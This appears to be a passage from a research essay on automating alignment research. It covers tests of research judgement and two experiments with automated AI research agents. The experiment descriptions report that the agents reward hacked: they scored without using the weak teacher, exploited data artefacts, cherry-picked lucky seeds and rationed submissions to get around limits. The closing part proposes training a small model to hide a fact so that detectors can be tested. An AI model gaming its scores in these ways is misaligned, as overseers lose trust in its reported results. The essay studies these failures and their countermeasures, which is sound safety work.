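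Carlsmith replied that this applies to every field where people want good suggestions from AI. A company can't be sure that its model has suggested the best possible neural network design either, but it can test the designs it gets. The commenter largely accepted this as an answer to the claim that alignment is unusually hard. But he expected that if heavy reinforcement learning failed to make models good at conceptual work, it wouldn't make them very good at normal science either, because normal science also involves conceptual work.

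Another commenter wrote that some scientists recognise a good theory early, from hints and indirect evidence, while others have to wait until the direct evidence is overwhelming. Because that evidence eventually arrives, scientists abandon bad theories and learn whose judgement to trust. Philosophy has no such evidence, so people with poor judgement can keep their influence. If this is right, checkable research is a good place to identify agents that recognise good ideas early, because later evidence will show which agents were right. Whether the same agents would also be right where such evidence never arrives remains an open question.

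One participant suggested a lower standard, that the model should raise important considerations about as often as human researchers do. A laboratory could test this by taking arguments with a serious gap that experts discovered only later, removing every mention of the gap, and counting how often models and people approve the arguments anyway. If a model approves 60% of these flawed arguments, its approval of a new one gives little assurance. As with planted dead ends, the test covers only the kinds of gap that somebody eventually found.

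### Automated researchers on measurable problems

Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 that put the first part of Carlsmith's plan into practice. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. It resembles the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

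PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score here is what the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered at most 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Some of their successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. But the agents didn't choose all of their directions alone, and they did better when the researchers gave each one a different starting point. Without that, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers.

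The methods carried over only partly to new conditions. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was only half a point, which could be noise. They suspect they didn't extract enough information from the larger model. They also say the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

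The agents engaged in reward hacking too. In the mathematics data, they found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. In the programming data, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. They also repeated experiments with different random seeds and selected the lucky runs. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was severe, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Wen and colleagues therefore developed methods only on the chatbot data, which was harder to exploit, and kept the other two sets for testing.

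Chen, Wen and Kirchner took stronger precautions in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests, and their reward was the geometric mean of the improvements. A trick that works on only some of the tests therefore gets no reward. If a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is 0.

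The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about a further, withheld test. Before each run they had to write down their method and the reasons for it, which stopped them from inventing an explanation afterwards. Another model checked that their code matched the description. The top-ranked method for each behaviour improved the score on the withheld test in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues used that test to choose which methods to examine further, so they needed another one, in which an AI auditor held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no training in almost every case, and also on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test score to improve, their methods didn't generalise.

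Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and collected 30 that covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point made no clear difference. For problems with good measurements, agents may not need much help choosing a direction, because they can try so many.

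Chen and colleagues chose this kind of problem deliberately, and they accept the argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automation is more dangerous where flawed human judgement decides what counts as success. Both experiments gave existing models a goal, tools and a score, and neither trained them to be better researchers. The results show that agents can already do some measurable alignment research well, and that some of their methods work beyond the data they were developed on. The experiments don't test whether practice on such research would make an agent better at research that nobody can measure.

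### What would count as evidence of transfer?

To test whether training on checkable research improves a model's work on research without a visible score, a laboratory would need two copies of the same model. It would train one on checkable research and the other, for equally long, on checkable tasks that involve no research, such as programming exercises. Both copies would then attempt research without a visible score, and the laboratory would grade their work by a method it had not used in training either copy. Without the second copy, the laboratory could not tell whether an improvement was specific to research or came from general ability.

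TasteVal's hidden-score tasks could provide a first measurement. Suppose the copy with research training has a multiplier of 2 when it can see its score and 0.9 when it can't, while the other copy has multipliers of 1 and 0.5. The trained copy is then 2 times as efficient as the other with a score and 1.8 times as efficient without one, so most of the benefit of training carried over. If both copies had a multiplier of 0.5 without the score, none of the benefit would have carried over.

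The existing results are encouraging on this point. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with a visible score, and about 9.5 times as efficient without one. Whatever improved between the two models helped at least as much without the score, although four tasks are too few to establish this firmly. The models also differ in many ways besides any training on research, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of training was responsible. The experiment in which an agent improved on MIRA's causal graphs after training on other problems is closer to the right test, but that agent received a score after every investigation.

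Open questions would be a harder test. The laboratory could run shadow evaluations with both copies and have the original authors choose the better paper without knowing which copy wrote it. Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers. With 50 unpublished papers, the copy with research training would have to win at least 33 of the comparisons for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That would require 100 six-day runs and the cooperation of 50 research teams.

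Even 33 wins could mean only that the training had produced more polished writing. The result would be much more convincing if the same copy also abandoned more planted dead ends, kept more slow but sound directions, and approved fewer arguments with planted gaps. If its scores rose on checkable research while these measures stayed flat, the laboratory would have good reason to think the training had produced a better optimiser, not a better judge of directions.

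For some questions, such as whether a detector would work on a future model that hides what it represents as false, the laboratory can test only a substitute. It could train a small model to hide a known fact, ask an agent to build a detector without telling it how the model hides the fact, and see whether the detector finds it. The laboratory would then have to judge how closely the small model resembles the future one, and experts could reasonably disagree about that for years.
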